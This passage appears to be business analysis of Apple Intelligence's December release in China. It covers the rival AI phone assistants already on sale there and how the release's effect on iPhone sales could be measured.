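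Customers in China can already choose among several AI phones, so the December release will not give Apple something its competitors lack. The services that the CAC registered in July include Huawei's Xiaoyi, Oppo's AndesGPT, Samsung's Galaxy AI and on-device models from Vivo and Xiaomi. Nubia's entry uses the name of Doubao, the AI assistant from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Apple Intelligence features may remove a reason not to buy an iPhone, but they are less likely to persuade someone to give up a Huawei phone, which limits the extra sales Apple can expect. Image search is an especially weak selling point because anyone can already search with a photo in Baidu's app, on any phone.

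Apple's results for October to December 2026 will cover only the first days or weeks after the release, and will also include holiday sales and the first months of the iPhone 18 Pro. The following quarter should be more informative. The best comparison would be between mainland China and Hong Kong, where buyers already had Apple Intelligence. A larger improvement on the mainland would suggest that the features helped. Apple does not publish separate figures for the two, so the comparison will depend on market researchers' estimates.
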